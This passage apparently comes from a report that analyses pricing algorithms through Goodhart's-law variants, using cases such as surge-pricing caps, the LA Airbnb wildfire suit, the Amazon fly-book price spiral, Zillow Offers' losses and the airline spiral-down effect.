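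These rules would give very different limits for the same ride. Suppose the fare was $20 just before the emergency, the median fare at the same time a week earlier was $24, and the highest fare in the 60-day range, excluding the top three, was $56.

| Rule | Benchmark | Highest fare without a cost justification |
|---|---|---|
| New York's agreement with Uber, 2014 | Range of the previous 60 days, minus the three highest prices | $56.00 |
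| New York proposal, 2023 | Median at the same time one week earlier, plus 10% | $26.40 |
| California's 10% limit, if it applied to this ride | Price just before the emergency, plus 10% | $22.00 |

All three limits are based on prices the firm has recently charged. The 2014 agreement allows emergency prices as high as those on an exceptionally busy night, while the other two limits allow little more than an ordinary price.

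### The 10 per cent limit in Los Angeles

The California limit took effect in Los Angeles on 7 January 2025, when wildfires broke out and the governor declared a state of emergency. The fires killed at least 31 people and destroyed or damaged more than 16,000 structures (Stempel, *Airbnb Must Face LA Lawsuit Alleging Price Gouging During 2025 Wildfires*, 2026). Many residents suddenly needed somewhere to stay.

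In July 2025, Los Angeles sued Airbnb, the home-rental platform, alleging that prices had risen by more than 10 per cent on at least 2,000 properties, and possibly more than 3,000, between 7 and 17 January. According to the city, the increases came before Airbnb disabled Smart Pricing, an optional tool that adjusts a host's price to demand, in the Los Angeles area. The city is seeking civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation and an order to stop illegal rents, as Stempel reported when it filed the suit. The Los Angeles City Attorney's *City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto's Lawsuit Against Airbnb over Wildfire-Related Price Gouging* (2026) puts the number of properties at 2,600 or more.

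Airbnb disputes the allegations. At a hearing in June 2026, its lawyer argued that no case law requires it to "police" prices that hosts set with an optional tool, as Varona reports in *Airbnb Seeks Toss Of Calif.'s Wildfire Price-Gouging Suit* (2026). The company says that hosts who try to raise prices by more than 10 per cent receive an error message. LAist's *LA sues Airbnb, accusing rental platform of price gouging after January fires* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, praising Airbnb's efforts in January 2025. That month, Airbnb warned a host by email that it might return prices to their level before 7 January, according to Skift's *Airbnb Cracks Down on Price Gouging During LA Fires* (2025).

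In June 2026, Judge Robert Broadbelt refused to dismiss the suit. He ruled that Airbnb could have violated the law by advertising and charging the prices, as the city alleges, even if hosts set them. At this stage a judge considers only whether the alleged conduct would be illegal if it happened, so Broadbelt did not decide whether Airbnb had overcharged anyone or whether Smart Pricing had caused the increases.

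Airbnb and the city disagree partly about who the principal is. Airbnb says hosts set the prices, while the city says Airbnb sets them when Smart Pricing is on. In either case, the alleged failure would look extremal. Suppose a host charged $200 a night before the fires, which made the legal maximum $220, and the tool raised the price to $300 as demand grew. A three-night stay would bring in $240 more than the legal maximum but could lead to a penalty of up to $2,500. The same price would have been lawful a day earlier, and the tool could not have learned of the change from booking data from before 7 January. This is the same kind of regime change as the competitor at 45 in the earlier example, except that anyone who knew the law could have programmed the limit in advance.

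A smaller case from the same fires ended in July 2026, when the owner of the Langham hotel in Pasadena agreed to pay $300,000 in civil penalties and $20,000 in investigation costs. It must also refund guests at least $216,795, the amount they paid above the legal maximum, according to the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office's *Langham to Pay $320,000 to the LA County District Attorney's Office* (2026). The refunds cancel the gain from the excess charges. If the hotel would have had the same bookings at the legal maximum, the company ended up $320,000 worse off, before legal fees and damage to its reputation.

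The Langham's owner did not admit liability. The hotel's managers blamed an automated tool that "temporarily generated a limited number of unintended rates", according to ABC7's *Owner of Pasadena's Langham hotel to pay $320K* (2026). This explanation leaves the mechanism unclear. The case would be a good example of the extremal variant if the tool responded normally to demand without a legal limit in its settings, but it would not be a Goodhart effect if a software fault made the tool miscalculate. The refund total covers January to April 2025, which seems a long time for a temporary problem, although most of the overcharges may have come in the first weeks. The settlement requires the company to modify its pricing systems so that they don't raise prices unlawfully in a declared emergency.

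### The defence of emergency surge

Many economists would object to calling these high prices failures. They argue that a high fare during a shortage draws more drivers onto the road and rations rides, because people who can wait or walk leave the cars to others.

*Uber Agrees to End Surge Pricing During NY Emergencies*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, argues against the New York cap on the grounds that without higher fares, drivers would stay at home in a snowstorm and people would be left without rides. Suppose 100 people want to leave an area at the normal fare, but only 60 cars are available. If at twice the fare 80 people still want a ride and 80 cars are available, 20 more people get away.

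A higher fare can help even if no extra drivers come, because it reduces the number of requests and so keeps more cars close to the remaining riders. When cars are scarce, a simple dispatch system sends drivers to distant riders, so they spend more time driving empty. If each trip takes 20 minutes, a driver can complete 2.4 trips an hour when pickups take 5 minutes, but only 1.5 when they take 20. Some drivers then log off because they earn less, and pickups take even longer. Castillo, Knoepfle (who works for Uber) and Weyl call this a "wild goose chase" in a 2024 paper, which Uber summarises, and find that dynamic pricing and better dispatch help to prevent it.

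Uber also points to Las Vegas, where pandemic emergency rules banned surge pricing in 2020. It says thousands of riders were stranded at the airport and the shortage became so bad that the governor made an exemption. This is evidence that a long ban can do harm, but Uber has an interest in that conclusion, and the pandemic itself may have kept drivers away. The ban also lasted for months, not an hour or two after an attack.

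The argument that higher fares bring extra drivers is weakest at the start of an emergency. Drivers across the city need time to notice the higher fare and reach the area, and the police may have closed the roads. In the example, the 60 cars nearby would carry 60 people at either fare until others arrived. The higher fare would affect who got those rides and how much they paid. Later evidence also shows that drivers can provoke surges themselves, so some of the drivers who respond may have helped cause the higher fare.

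Hotel rooms are a harder test because their supply is fixed in the short run. The Langham has 413 rooms, suites and cottages. Suppose that after a fire 600 households want one at a capped price of $330, but only 413 would want one at $500. At either price, 413 households get a place. The higher price transfers about $70,000 a night from guests to the hotel and favours those who can pay, whereas under the cap the places go to whoever books first. A higher price might still persuade some families to share a room or stay with relatives, which would free rooms for others.

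Airbnb falls between these two cases. Raising the price of an existing listing doesn't add a home, but the prospect of higher rent may persuade other owners to offer a spare room within days. Much of the defence of higher prices therefore depends on how quickly supply can respond and whether a business can attract it in another way. A ride-hailing company can keep fares normal for riders and pay drivers extra from its own funds, which preserves the incentive to drive but means that fares no longer ration rides.

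Even where the economists' defence is right, it concerns the good of riders and drivers as a whole. A fare can help more people leave a dangerous area and still harm the company's reputation by more than the revenue is worth. Such a fare would still be a failure by the standard of the principal's goal, though it might stop being one if the public came to accept the defence.

### A book for $23.7 million

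Extreme prices can occur without an emergency. In April 2011, a member of Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's out-of-print classic. Fifteen used copies were on sale from $35.54. The two new copies were listed at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. Eisen followed the prices for ten days and published his analysis on his blog on 22 April as *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

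He worked out that each seller was setting its price by the other's. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) names the sellers as profnath and bordeebook. Their rules were:

profnath's price = 0.9983 × bordeebook's price
bordeebook's price = 1.270589 × profnath's price

The first rule slightly undercuts the other new copy, a sensible way to win a sale. The second is odder because it prices the seller's copy 27 per cent above its rival's. Perhaps bordeebook did not have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one, in which case it needed a margin.

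Each rule is harmless if the other seller's price stays fixed. Together they multiply prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, in every round. Starting from $100, bordeebook's price would be $127 after one round, $161 after two and $204 after three. It would take about 52 rounds to reach $23,698,655.93, the actual peak on 18 April.

The peak price was almost exactly ten rounds of repricing above the $2,198,177.95 that Eisen first saw. He watched from 8 to 18 April, according to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), so the sellers seem to have completed one round a day. At that pace, a climb from $100 would have begun in late February and gone uncorrected for about seven weeks. Profnath then noticed, and prices returned more or less to normal.

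The extremal label fits the cause of these extreme prices poorly, because Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a result of optimisation, and neither seller's rule maximised anything. The label fits poorly even if each seller is treated as using the other's price as a proxy for what customers would pay, a proxy that became useless once the price was far above what anyone would pay for the book. An extremal failure should stop when the price returns to its usual range, but if both sellers had gone back to $100 and kept the same rules, the price would have passed $1 million again in 39 rounds.

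Each seller's program wrongly treated the other's price as independent information about the market. A competitor's price is useful information when the competitor is watching the market, but here it was only the seller's own earlier price multiplied by a constant. This resembles the causal variant, in which a program wrongly treats a response as independent evidence, but it doesn't match any of the three interventions that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. It wasn't adversarial either, since neither seller appears to have been trying to exploit the other's program. The case is best described as an interaction between two algorithms that produced an extreme result.

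For rules of this kind, the condition for a runaway is simple. Prices rise without limit if the two multipliers have a product above 1, stay level if it equals 1, and fall if it is below 1. Neither seller could have found this out by testing its own rule against a fixed price. An upper limit of $200 would have stopped the climb in the third round, even though the failure doesn't belong clearly to the variant for which such limits seem best suited. (How caps perform against the other variants is a question for later.)

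### How often such failures happen

The same arithmetic suggests why it is hard to judge how often runaway repricing happens. If each bookseller had set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, the price would have halved in about 204 rounds. A book that slowly drops from $100 to $50 gets no press coverage, although the sellers may lose more money on it than on one listed at $23 million that nobody buys.

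Uber's systems now support more than 1.5 million trips an hour, so we can learn almost nothing from three notorious incidents about how often surge pricing goes wrong. To calculate a useful rate, we would need a list of emergencies, including those in which fares rose and nobody complained and those in which fares didn't rise.

The Los Angeles figures are larger but also omit the number of listings that used Smart Pricing. Better Neighbors LA, a coalition of housing activists, reported more than 3,200 cases of alleged gouging, including 1,450 in the city itself, according to Hospitality Today's *Did Airbnb overcharge evacuees after L.A. fires?* (2025). The city attorney's figure of at least 2,600 properties is much higher than the coalition's figure for the city. Airbnb told Skift that the overwhelming majority of its hosts were not gouging. Without the number of Smart Pricing listings, all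 of these statements could be true. If all 2,600 properties used the tool, its failure rate would be one in two among 5,200 listings and one in twenty among 52,000.

Some of the increases may have had nothing to do with the tool, since people also raise prices by hand in emergencies. The Los Angeles City Attorney's *Public Report Re: Price Gouging* (2026) lists cases against landlords, animal-boarding businesses and a seller of fire-protection materials after the same fires, and doesn't attribute any of those increases to an algorithm. To measure what Smart Pricing added, an analyst would need to compare similar homes with the tool on and off during those ten days, and know which price changes the hosts made themselves. Airbnb presumably has those records, and some may become evidence if the case goes to trial.

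## Company and court records on Zillow's overpayment for homes

The two booksellers lost little by asking absurd prices, because nobody had to pay them. A program that decides what its owner will pay is more exposed, since any seller can accept an offer that is too high. Zillow, an American property website, ran such a program from 2018 to 2021 for Zillow Offers, a service that bought homes directly from their owners, made some repairs and resold them. Zillow closed the service after heavy losses and its shareholders sued, so company accounts and court papers both describe what happened. Zillow Offers is therefore the best-documented candidate for the regressional variant in pricing, though that label is an interpretation and appears in neither set of records.

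### Instant cash offers

Firms like Zillow Offers are called iBuyers, short for "instant buyers". A homeowner who sells in the usual way lists the home and waits about 90 days for a buyer. An iBuyer values the home with a statistical model and makes a cash offer within hours (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020, *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*). It then lists the home for resale, so it has to commit to the purchase price before it knows the resale price.

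In *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington summarised the shareholders' complaint, which describes how Zillow set its offers. An owner looked up the Zestimate, the website's automated estimate of a home's current value, and asked for an offer. A pricing expert adjusted the estimate, and computer models then predicted how long the home would take to sell and how much its value would change in the meantime. In February 2021 Zillow began to make initial offers in some markets without the expert.

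### Why a valuation that is right on average can lose money

Suppose every home in a district is worth $300,000, and owners would accept $9,000 less for a quick and certain sale. A firm's pricing program values a third of the homes correctly, a third too low and a third too high by the same amount, so its average error is zero. The firm offers $9,000 less than each valuation. If every owner accepted, the firm would make an average of $9,000 a home before costs. But owners of the undervalued homes refuse, because they can get more elsewhere.

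| Valuation error | Discount owners will accept | Offers owners accept | Average price paid | Gain or loss per home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±$15,000 | $9,000 | $291,000 and $306,000 | $298,500 | +$1,500 |
| ±$30,000 | $9,000 | $291,000 and $321,000 | $306,000 | −$6,000 |
| ±$15,000 | $2,000 | $306,000 | $306,000 | −$6,000 |
| ±$30,000 | $2,000 | $321,000 | $321,000 | −$21,000 |

The last two rows represent a market in which homes sell within days, so owners will give up very little money for a faster sale. Only those whose homes are overvalued still accept the offer.

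The owners in this example need only a fair idea of what their homes would sell for, not private knowledge about them. If several iBuyers compete, owners don't need even that. An owner who takes the highest of three equally noisy offers will, on average, accept one that is 0.85 standard deviations too high. This is the winner's curse, which was first described in auctions.

Owners may also know things that aren't in the data, such as a damp smell or a noisy neighbour. If two homes look identical in the data, the owner of the worse one has more reason to accept the same offer. Economists call this adverse selection, and it makes the loss harder to fix because the missing information may be impossible to get without a long inspection.

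In the earlier example of ten candle prices, the shop chose the price, and its choice was sensible even if the result was disappointing. A firm that buys homes is in a worse position because sellers choose which offers to accept, and when the firm overvalues a home, it pays the excess in cash.

### What iBuyers bought before 2019

Buchak and colleagues examined property deeds and listings from 2013 to 2018 in Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County, near Atlanta. The deeds included more than 6,000 purchases and sales by iBuyers. These firms resold homes for about 5 per cent more than they had paid. Most of this spread came from paying 3.6 per cent less than other buyers did for similar homes in the same postcode and quarter, or about $9,000 less on an average house. They also resold at a premium of about 1.6 per cent. On top of the spread, the firms collected fees from sellers,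 but they had to pay for staff, finance, repairs and property taxes. An average overpayment of a few per cent could therefore remove most of their profit.

To see how far iBuyers relied on formulas, Buchak and colleagues modelled sale prices using publicly available features, such as floor area and age, along with the postcode and quarter. These features explained over 80 per cent of the variation in prices when an iBuyer was involved and 68 per cent in other sales. The gap suggests that ordinary buyers consider things that the iBuyers' models leave out. Part of it may reflect the homes that iBuyers chose, which were mostly fairly new, standard houses.

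Buchak and colleagues used sales from 2006 to 2012, before iBuyers existed, to find out which kinds of home a formula prices badly, such as those on large plots. iBuyers later bought nothing in the quarter of the market that was hardest to price, even in cities where they were active. Among the homes they did buy, they earned the lowest returns on those that were harder to price. Adverse selection would produce both patterns, although lower returns could also mean that unusual homes cost more to hold and sell.

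A pattern in returns can't show how much each cause matters, so the economists also built a mathematical model of the housing market and matched it to the data. In the model, some homes need a repair that the owner knows about but the iBuyer may not. If iBuyers couldn't tell good homes from bad ones at all, their share of sales would fall from about 5 per cent to just over 1 per cent. The hidden repair that best fitted the data cost only $1,490, but iBuyers' margins were so thin that even small errors were enough to restrict their business.

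### The third quarter of 2021

Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 between July and September 2021, according to its letter to shareholders. On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would wind down Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them in the third quarter than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet bought, presumably because it had already agreed to the prices.

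Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated" and that expanding further would make earnings too volatile.

The losses at Zillow Offers did not show up in its revenue, which reached $1.17 billion in the quarter, more than six times the figure a year earlier. The division that ran the program lost $422 million before tax that quarter, after losing about $118 million in the first half of the year, when home prices were rising.

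### Project Ketchup

The shareholders gave a different account from Barton's. According to their complaint, he set a target in 2019 for Zillow to buy and sell 5,000 homes a month by 2024. Larger volumes were supposed to lower the cost of handling each home and help Zillow catch up with Opendoor and Offerpad, which had started earlier. By spring 2021, Zillow was missing its purchase targets. Former employees said the company had been underestimating how fast home prices were rising.

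In June, Zillow announced that its valuation model would respond faster to market trends. The complaint alleges that managers also began a programme called Project Ketchup, in which they added "overlays" to the offers that the algorithm and pricing analysts had recommended. These overlays raised offers by an average of 4 to 8 per cent across all markets between about June and August.

Zillow allegedly tried to make up for overpaying by asking contractors to renovate more homes for less money, and contractors began to refuse the work. Unfinished homes then piled up, which allegedly added to interest costs and left Zillow exposed to market changes for longer. In its November announcement, Zillow also mentioned limited capacity for renovation and resale, but didn't connect this with overpaying.

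These claims remain unproven. In December 2022 Judge Thomas Zilly let most of the suit go ahead without deciding whether they were true. Zillow denied fraud. Its lawyers said it had disclosed the risks of a new business that "simply did not work out" (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won’t hear Zillow’s bid to escape investor class action*).

In July 2026 the district court scheduled a trial for September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. Zillow had meanwhile asked the Supreme Court to review a ruling that let shareholders sue as a group, but the Court refused on 5 October 2026, according to its docket for *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026). On 28 October Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle, without admitting wrongdoing, according to Stempel (2026), *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*. Insurance will cover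 about $48 million. A trial is now unlikely, though a judge still has to approve the settlement. Hagens Berman (2026), the shareholders' law firm, said it would ask for preliminary approval.

The case concerned what Zillow told investors between August and November 2021. Even a trial might not have settled why it overpaid.

### Noise, the market, the sellers or the managers

Averaged over the 9,680 homes Zillow bought in the quarter, the write-down was about $31,400 per home. Zillow sold homes for about $387,000 on average in those months, so the write-down was roughly 8 per cent of a typical price. The average valuation error may have been smaller, because accounting rules make a firm write down homes worth less than they cost but don't let it write up homes worth more.

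Ordinary noise in the valuations, the purest regressional explanation, fits the timing badly. Noise would have cost Zillow money in every quarter, but Jeremy Wacksman, the chief operating officer, told investors in September 2021 that Zillow had made about 5.8 per cent on each home in the second quarter, when it aimed to stay within 2 per cent of breaking even. Noise also averages out over many homes. If errors on single homes were independent and had a standard deviation of 10 per cent, their average over 9,680 homes would have a standard deviation of only about 0.1 per cent. Selection by sellers would turn such errors into a loss, but a steady one that Zillow could have allowed for in its offers. The volatility Barton complained of points to an error that affected many homes at once.

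A change in the housing market could cause such an error. Wacksman credited a good part of the second-quarter profit to rising home prices, and a model trained on data from a boom may predict that the boom will continue. This can hurt the company even if prices keep rising. If a program predicts that a $400,000 home will gain 1.5 per cent a month for four months and it gains only 0.5 per cent a month, the home sells for about $16,500 less than predicted, or 4 per cent of its original value. This would be an extremal failure, because the relation the program had learned no longer held. Barton's statement supports this explanation, but this is also the explanation that reflects least badly on management.

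Buchak and colleagues emphasise that sellers can know more about their homes than an iBuyer does. They decline to speculate about why Zillow expanded so aggressively, but argue that 2021 was a bad time to do it. In June 2021 the typical home found a buyer in under 30 days in about 67 per cent of American metropolitan areas, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. When homes sell that fast, an iBuyer's speed is worth little to sellers, and those who still accept its offers tend to be the ones whose homes it has overvalued. In their simulation of a market like this, about 80 per cent of the homes that an iBuyer judged sound and bought were poor. Their model implies that iBuyers should have bought less in 2021, and Zillow's competitors did seem to cut back late in the year.

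Hidden defects of the size that Buchak and colleagues estimated can't explain the loss. If every home that Zillow bought in the quarter had needed the $1,490 repair, the total would have been $14.4 million, less than 5 per cent of the write-down. Buchak and colleagues warn that valuation errors could be much larger outside the easy markets that iBuyers chose before 2019. Sellers in 2021 may also have exploited larger errors than hidden defects, such as a valuation that was too high for their whole neighbourhood. The study's data end in 2018, so they include none of the homes that Zillow bought in the quarter.

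The alleged overlays could account for between half and nearly all of the average write-down. Without an extra 4 to 8 per cent on each offer, the homes would have cost $15,000 to $31,000 less. However, the overlays explain less of the fall from the second quarter's profit of 5.8 per cent. Subtracting 4 to 8 points from that profit leaves between +1.8 and −2.2 per cent, almost exactly the range that Wacksman described as the aim, so the overlays may have looked like a reasonable correction to a program that had been bidding too low. The market, selection or extra costs would have to account for the other 6 to 10 points needed to reach a loss of about 8 per cent. This calculation is rough because the second-quarter figure describes completed sales, while the write-down is an estimate for homes that Zillow still held.

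Overlays and selection by sellers also interact, so their effects can't simply be added together. If managers added 6 per cent of a home's value, or $18,000, to every offer in the first row of the table, all the owners would accept, including those whose homes the program undervalued. Selection would disappear and the firm would buy 50 per cent more homes, but it would lose $9,000 on each home instead of making $1,500.

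If the shareholders' account is right, managers chose the proxy that failed, the number of homes bought. Rising purchases are a good sign when owners are accepting fair offers, but managers can also raise the number by paying more, which doesn't make the business healthier. This looks like a causal Goodhart effect in which the algorithm played a minor role.

The available figures suggest that the market and the overlays mattered more than noise in individual valuations. Zillow's records could test this. If sellers' choices caused the loss, homes whose owners refused an offer should have later sold for more, relative to the program's valuation, than the ones Zillow bought. A wrong market forecast would have affected both groups about equally. The contribution of the overlays is simply the difference between each offer and the price that the program recommended. (How the taxonomy should treat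 such mixed cases is a matter for later.)

### Paying part of the price after resale

The firm can protect itself from sellers who accept only the high offers by offering less, but it has to cut its offers by more than its average overpayment. In the second row of the table, the homes it buys are worth $15,000 less than their valuations on average. If it cuts every offer by $15,000, owners of correctly valued homes refuse, so it buys only the overvalued ones and still loses $6,000 on each. It has to cut offers by more than $21,000 to make money, and by then it buys only half as many homes as before. The shrinkage calculation for the ten prices assumed a fixed set of options, but here each correction changes which homes the firm can buy.

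The firm could also make the payment depend on the resale price. Suppose a program values two homes at $300,000 each, but one has a hidden defect that reduces its value to $280,000. If the firm pays $291,000 for each, it gains $9,000 on the sound home and loses $11,000 on the other. Instead, it could pay $240,000 upfront and, after the resale, pass on the rest of the proceeds minus a $9,000 fee. The owner of the sound home then receives $291,000 in total, and the owner of the defective one receives $271,000. The firm earns $9,000 on each before costs, and the seller gains nothing by hiding the defect.

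This arrangement would also have protected Zillow against a wrong market forecast, since each seller would have shared the shortfall. That shared risk is the main drawback for sellers, who come to an iBuyer for certainty and may need all their money for the next home. The firm would also have less reason to get a good price, because any extra $1,000 would go to the former owner. Letting the firm keep a small share of the proceeds would help, but it would also bring back a little of the original problem. The scheme would not restrain managers with a volume target, who could raise the first payment.

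A longer inspection is the more traditional remedy. Buchak and colleagues simulated a buyer that was as accurate as an iBuyer but took ten days longer to complete a purchase, and its market share fell below 1 per cent. Most of an iBuyer's customers are in a hurry, so the firm can't spend much time learning what they know about their homes. Avoiding homes that a formula prices badly costs less, and iBuyers were already doing it. The natural extension would be to buy fewer homes when the market speeds up, but that conflicts with a target of 5,000 homes a month.

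### Inflated winners in online tests

Online businesses face a milder form of the winner's curse when they test prices or product changes on some customers and keep whichever prices or changes do well. Minyong Lee and Milan Shen described the problem at Airbnb in 2018. Adding up the measured gains of the changes a company launches overstates their total effect. Mudd and colleagues' shrinkage method at Meta, covered earlier, addresses the same bias.

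The overstatement can be large. Suppose each change really raises revenue by 0.5 per cent, the test has a standard error of 1 percentage point, and the company launches only changes with a measured gain above 2 per cent. Their measured gains will average about 2.4 per cent, nearly five times the true figure.

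## Field experiments and sales data on prices that raise revenue but erode demand

When noise has inflated the result for a winning price, retesting corrects it. But more data of the same kind don't help a seller whose records misstate the effect of a price change, or one who has correctly measured a price's effect on the wrong quantity. Both problems belong to the causal variant. That label is this report's interpretation, since the researchers cited below were studying demand estimation, airline seats and customers' anger.

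### What a biased estimate costs

Price confounding usually makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. In the earlier hotel example, it made demand appear to rise with price. If prices have also changed for reasons unrelated to demand, the bias is smaller and may cost surprisingly little.

Suppose a shop's average daily demand is 100 minus the price, and it has sold about 50 units a day at a price of about 50. Its program fits a straight line through that point and charges the price that maximizes revenue along that line. The true slope is −1, so each extra unit of price loses one sale a day.

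| Estimated slope | Price charged | True daily revenue | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 50.0 | 2,500 | none |
| −0.9 | 52.8 | 2,492 | 0.3% |
| −0.8 | 56.3 | 2,461 | 1.6% |
| −0.5 | 75.0 | 1,875 | 25% |

Small pricing errors lose little revenue because revenue hardly changes near its peak, but the loss grows with the square of the error. If the program estimated the slope of demand to be zero, it would raise the price without limit.

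In *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational Data-Driven Optimization*, Kallus and Bertsimas (2023) study sellers who can't determine the true effect of price from their records but can still choose the price with the highest predicted revenue. Kallus and Bertsimas derive limits on how much revenue this choice can lose, and a statistical test of whether the chosen price does worse than the best one. They apply the test to data on interest rates, which are the price of a loan, and conclude that the approach can be powerful in practice but has some limitations. This is a fair defence of using imperfect data, though such a test can also fail to detect a loss because there are too few records.

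An airline that wants to change its whole pricing policy faces a further difficulty. According to *Machine Learning based Framework for Robust Price-Sensitivity Estimation* (2022), a complex model fitted directly to demand can't generally predict sales at prices outside the observed range, or at prices that depart from the policy behind the data. The paper proposes predicting the price the airline would normally charge and the number of seats it would normally sell, then comparing how actual prices and sales deviate from those predictions.

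For example, an airline might predict from its records a fare of $200 and sales of 80 seats for a certain flight. If it charged $210 and sold 76, the fare would be 5 per cent above the prediction and sales 5 per cent below, an elasticity of −1. Real estimates would use thousands of flights. But if a manager added the $10 because of a football final that isn't in the data, the fans' bookings would hide part of the price effect. The method removes only the confounding that the baseline predictions can account for.

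### The spiral-down effect

All these losses come from a single decision based on old records. They can grow much larger when a program's decisions also affect the data it uses next.

An airline that sells the same seats at two fares must decide how many to hold back for full-fare passengers, who often book late. This number is called the protection level. Under the standard method, Littlewood's rule, the airline holds back another seat as long as the full fare times the chance of selling that seat at full fare is more than the discount fare. With fares of $200 and $100, the airline stops when the chance falls to one half, so it protects about as many seats as a typical flight sells at full fare.

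The airline has to estimate that demand, usually from past full-fare sales. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) shows that this procedure can be self-defeating if the airline makes wrong assumptions about its customers. The usual mistake is to treat full-fare and discount passengers as separate groups, when some people would pay the full fare if they had to but take the discount when they can.

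In a simplified example, a flight has 100 seats and 95 customers. Eighty book first and buy a discount ticket if one is available, or a full-fare ticket if not. The other 15 book late and always pay full fare. The program protects 60 seats for full-fare sale on the first flight, and on each later flight it protects as many seats as it sold at full fare on the previous one.

| Flight | Seats protected | Discount tickets sold | Full-fare tickets sold | Revenue |
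|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 55 | $15,000 |
| 2 | 55 | 45 | 50 | $14,500 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 45 | $14,000 |
| 9 | 20 | 80 | 15 | $11,000 |
| 10 | 15 | 80 | 15 | $11,000 |

On the first flight, the airline sells 40 discount tickets. The remaining 40 flexible customers and the 15 late ones pay full fare, and five seats stay empty. The program lowers its estimate of full-fare demand from 60 to 55 and releases five more seats at the discount. Five more flexible customers then buy discount tickets, so recorded full-fare demand falls to 50, and the program releases another five seats.

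By the tenth flight, the program forecasts 15 full-fare passengers and gets exactly 15, yet revenue is 42 per cent below the $19,000 the airline would earn by offering no discounts. Checking the forecast against actual sales would therefore not reveal the problem. Full-fare sales are low because discounts are available, but the program, like each of the two Amazon booksellers, treats the effect of its own last decision as new information about the market.

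In an earlier conference version, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) simulated a more realistic flight with 100 seats and a discount fare at 70 per cent of the full fare. Customers who buy only discount tickets book first, then flexible customers, then those who buy only full-fare tickets, with an average of 50 customers in each group. The best protection level is 95 seats. A manager who wrongly assumes two separate groups of 75 would protect 70 seats, which loses about 6 per cent of the attainable revenue.

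That manager would do better to stop there. When the program updated the protection level after each flight from recorded full-fare sales, the level drifted down from 100 seats to the worst possible value in all ten simulated runs. Revenue there is about a quarter below the best. In this example the airline usually sells every discount ticket it offers, which leaves only the protected seats, so full-fare sales can't exceed the protection level. A program that lowers the level whenever full-fare sales don't exceed it will therefore lower it after most flights.

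The decline may be too slow to notice. The simulations covered 2,000 flights, which would take a daily service more than five years. Kleywegt and colleagues say that some practitioners know of the effect, which suggests that real airlines have run into it. But their own evidence is theorems and simulations, which don't measure how much money airlines have lost.

### Leaving out a rival's price

The spiral began with something missing from the airline's model, namely what else was on sale. Competitors' prices can be missing in the same way. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulate two sellers whose programs test prices and record their own profits while ignoring each other. In their main example, each seller's sales follow this formula:

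sales = 0.48 − 0.9 × own price + 0.6 × rival's price

If the two prices vary independently, a seller's tests reveal the true slope of −0.9. If they rise and fall together, every price increase coincides with one by the rival, which sends some customers back. The seller then measures a slope of −0.9 + 0.6 = −0.3, so its customers appear only a third as sensitive to price as they are. (The main paper calls this an overestimate of price sensitivity, but the algebra in the online appendix, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020), shows that customers seem less sensitive.)

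Independent pricing programs can coordinate their prices without communicating. In the simulations, two identical programs each add a bonus to the average profit at every price, with a larger bonus for prices they have rarely tried, and then charge the price with the highest total. Because this method follows a fixed formula, the programs tend to try the same prices at the same time when sales contain little random noise. With the steadiest demand, the median price was 0.75, compared with a competitive price of 0.40.

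Each seller then earned only about 81 per cent of what it could have made by responding correctly to its rival's prices. But the rival was making the same mistake. By the formula above, two sellers charging 0.75 each earn about a third more than two charging 0.40. Both programs misjudge elasticity and both owners benefit, so this isn't a pricing failure as defined earlier unless the prices break a legal limit. (Collusion between learning algorithms is a subject for later.)

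Hansen and colleagues also examined prices for 830 best-selling products on Amazon in 2014 and 2015. For many of these products, the top two sellers' prices moved either almost independently or almost in step, as in the simulations. The data don't include the sellers' algorithms, costs or sales, so they can't show whether any seller misjudged its own elasticity.

### Adding random changes to the price

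A pricing program can correct for confounding by making random price changes itself. In a method Nambiar, Simchi-Levi and Wang proposed in 2019, the program adds a small random amount to the price it would otherwise charge and estimates elasticity from those random amounts.

Suppose a shop's demand is 90 minus the price on quiet days and 110 minus the price on busy days. An experienced manager charges 45 on quiet days and 55 on busy days, the best price for each. The records don't show which days were busy, only sales of 45 at the lower price and 55 at the higher one, so raising the price appears to increase sales.

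Now the shop tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to raise or lower its price by 2. When it raises the price, it sells 43 on a quiet day and 53 on a busy one, an average of 48. When it lowers the price, it sells 47 and 57, an average of 52. A price 4 higher therefore reduces average sales by 4, which gives the correct slope of −1. The shop does not need to know which days are busy, because the coin is equally likely to raise the price on either kind of day.

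Each random price change costs some revenue, and smaller changes take longer to produce a reliable estimate. The next table assumes that sales vary for reasons other than price with a standard deviation of 10, and that the shop wants to estimate the slope with a standard error of no more than 0.1.

| Random change in price | Revenue lost per day | Days needed | Total revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
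| ±2 | 4 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| ±5 | 25 | 400 | 10,000 |
| ±10 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

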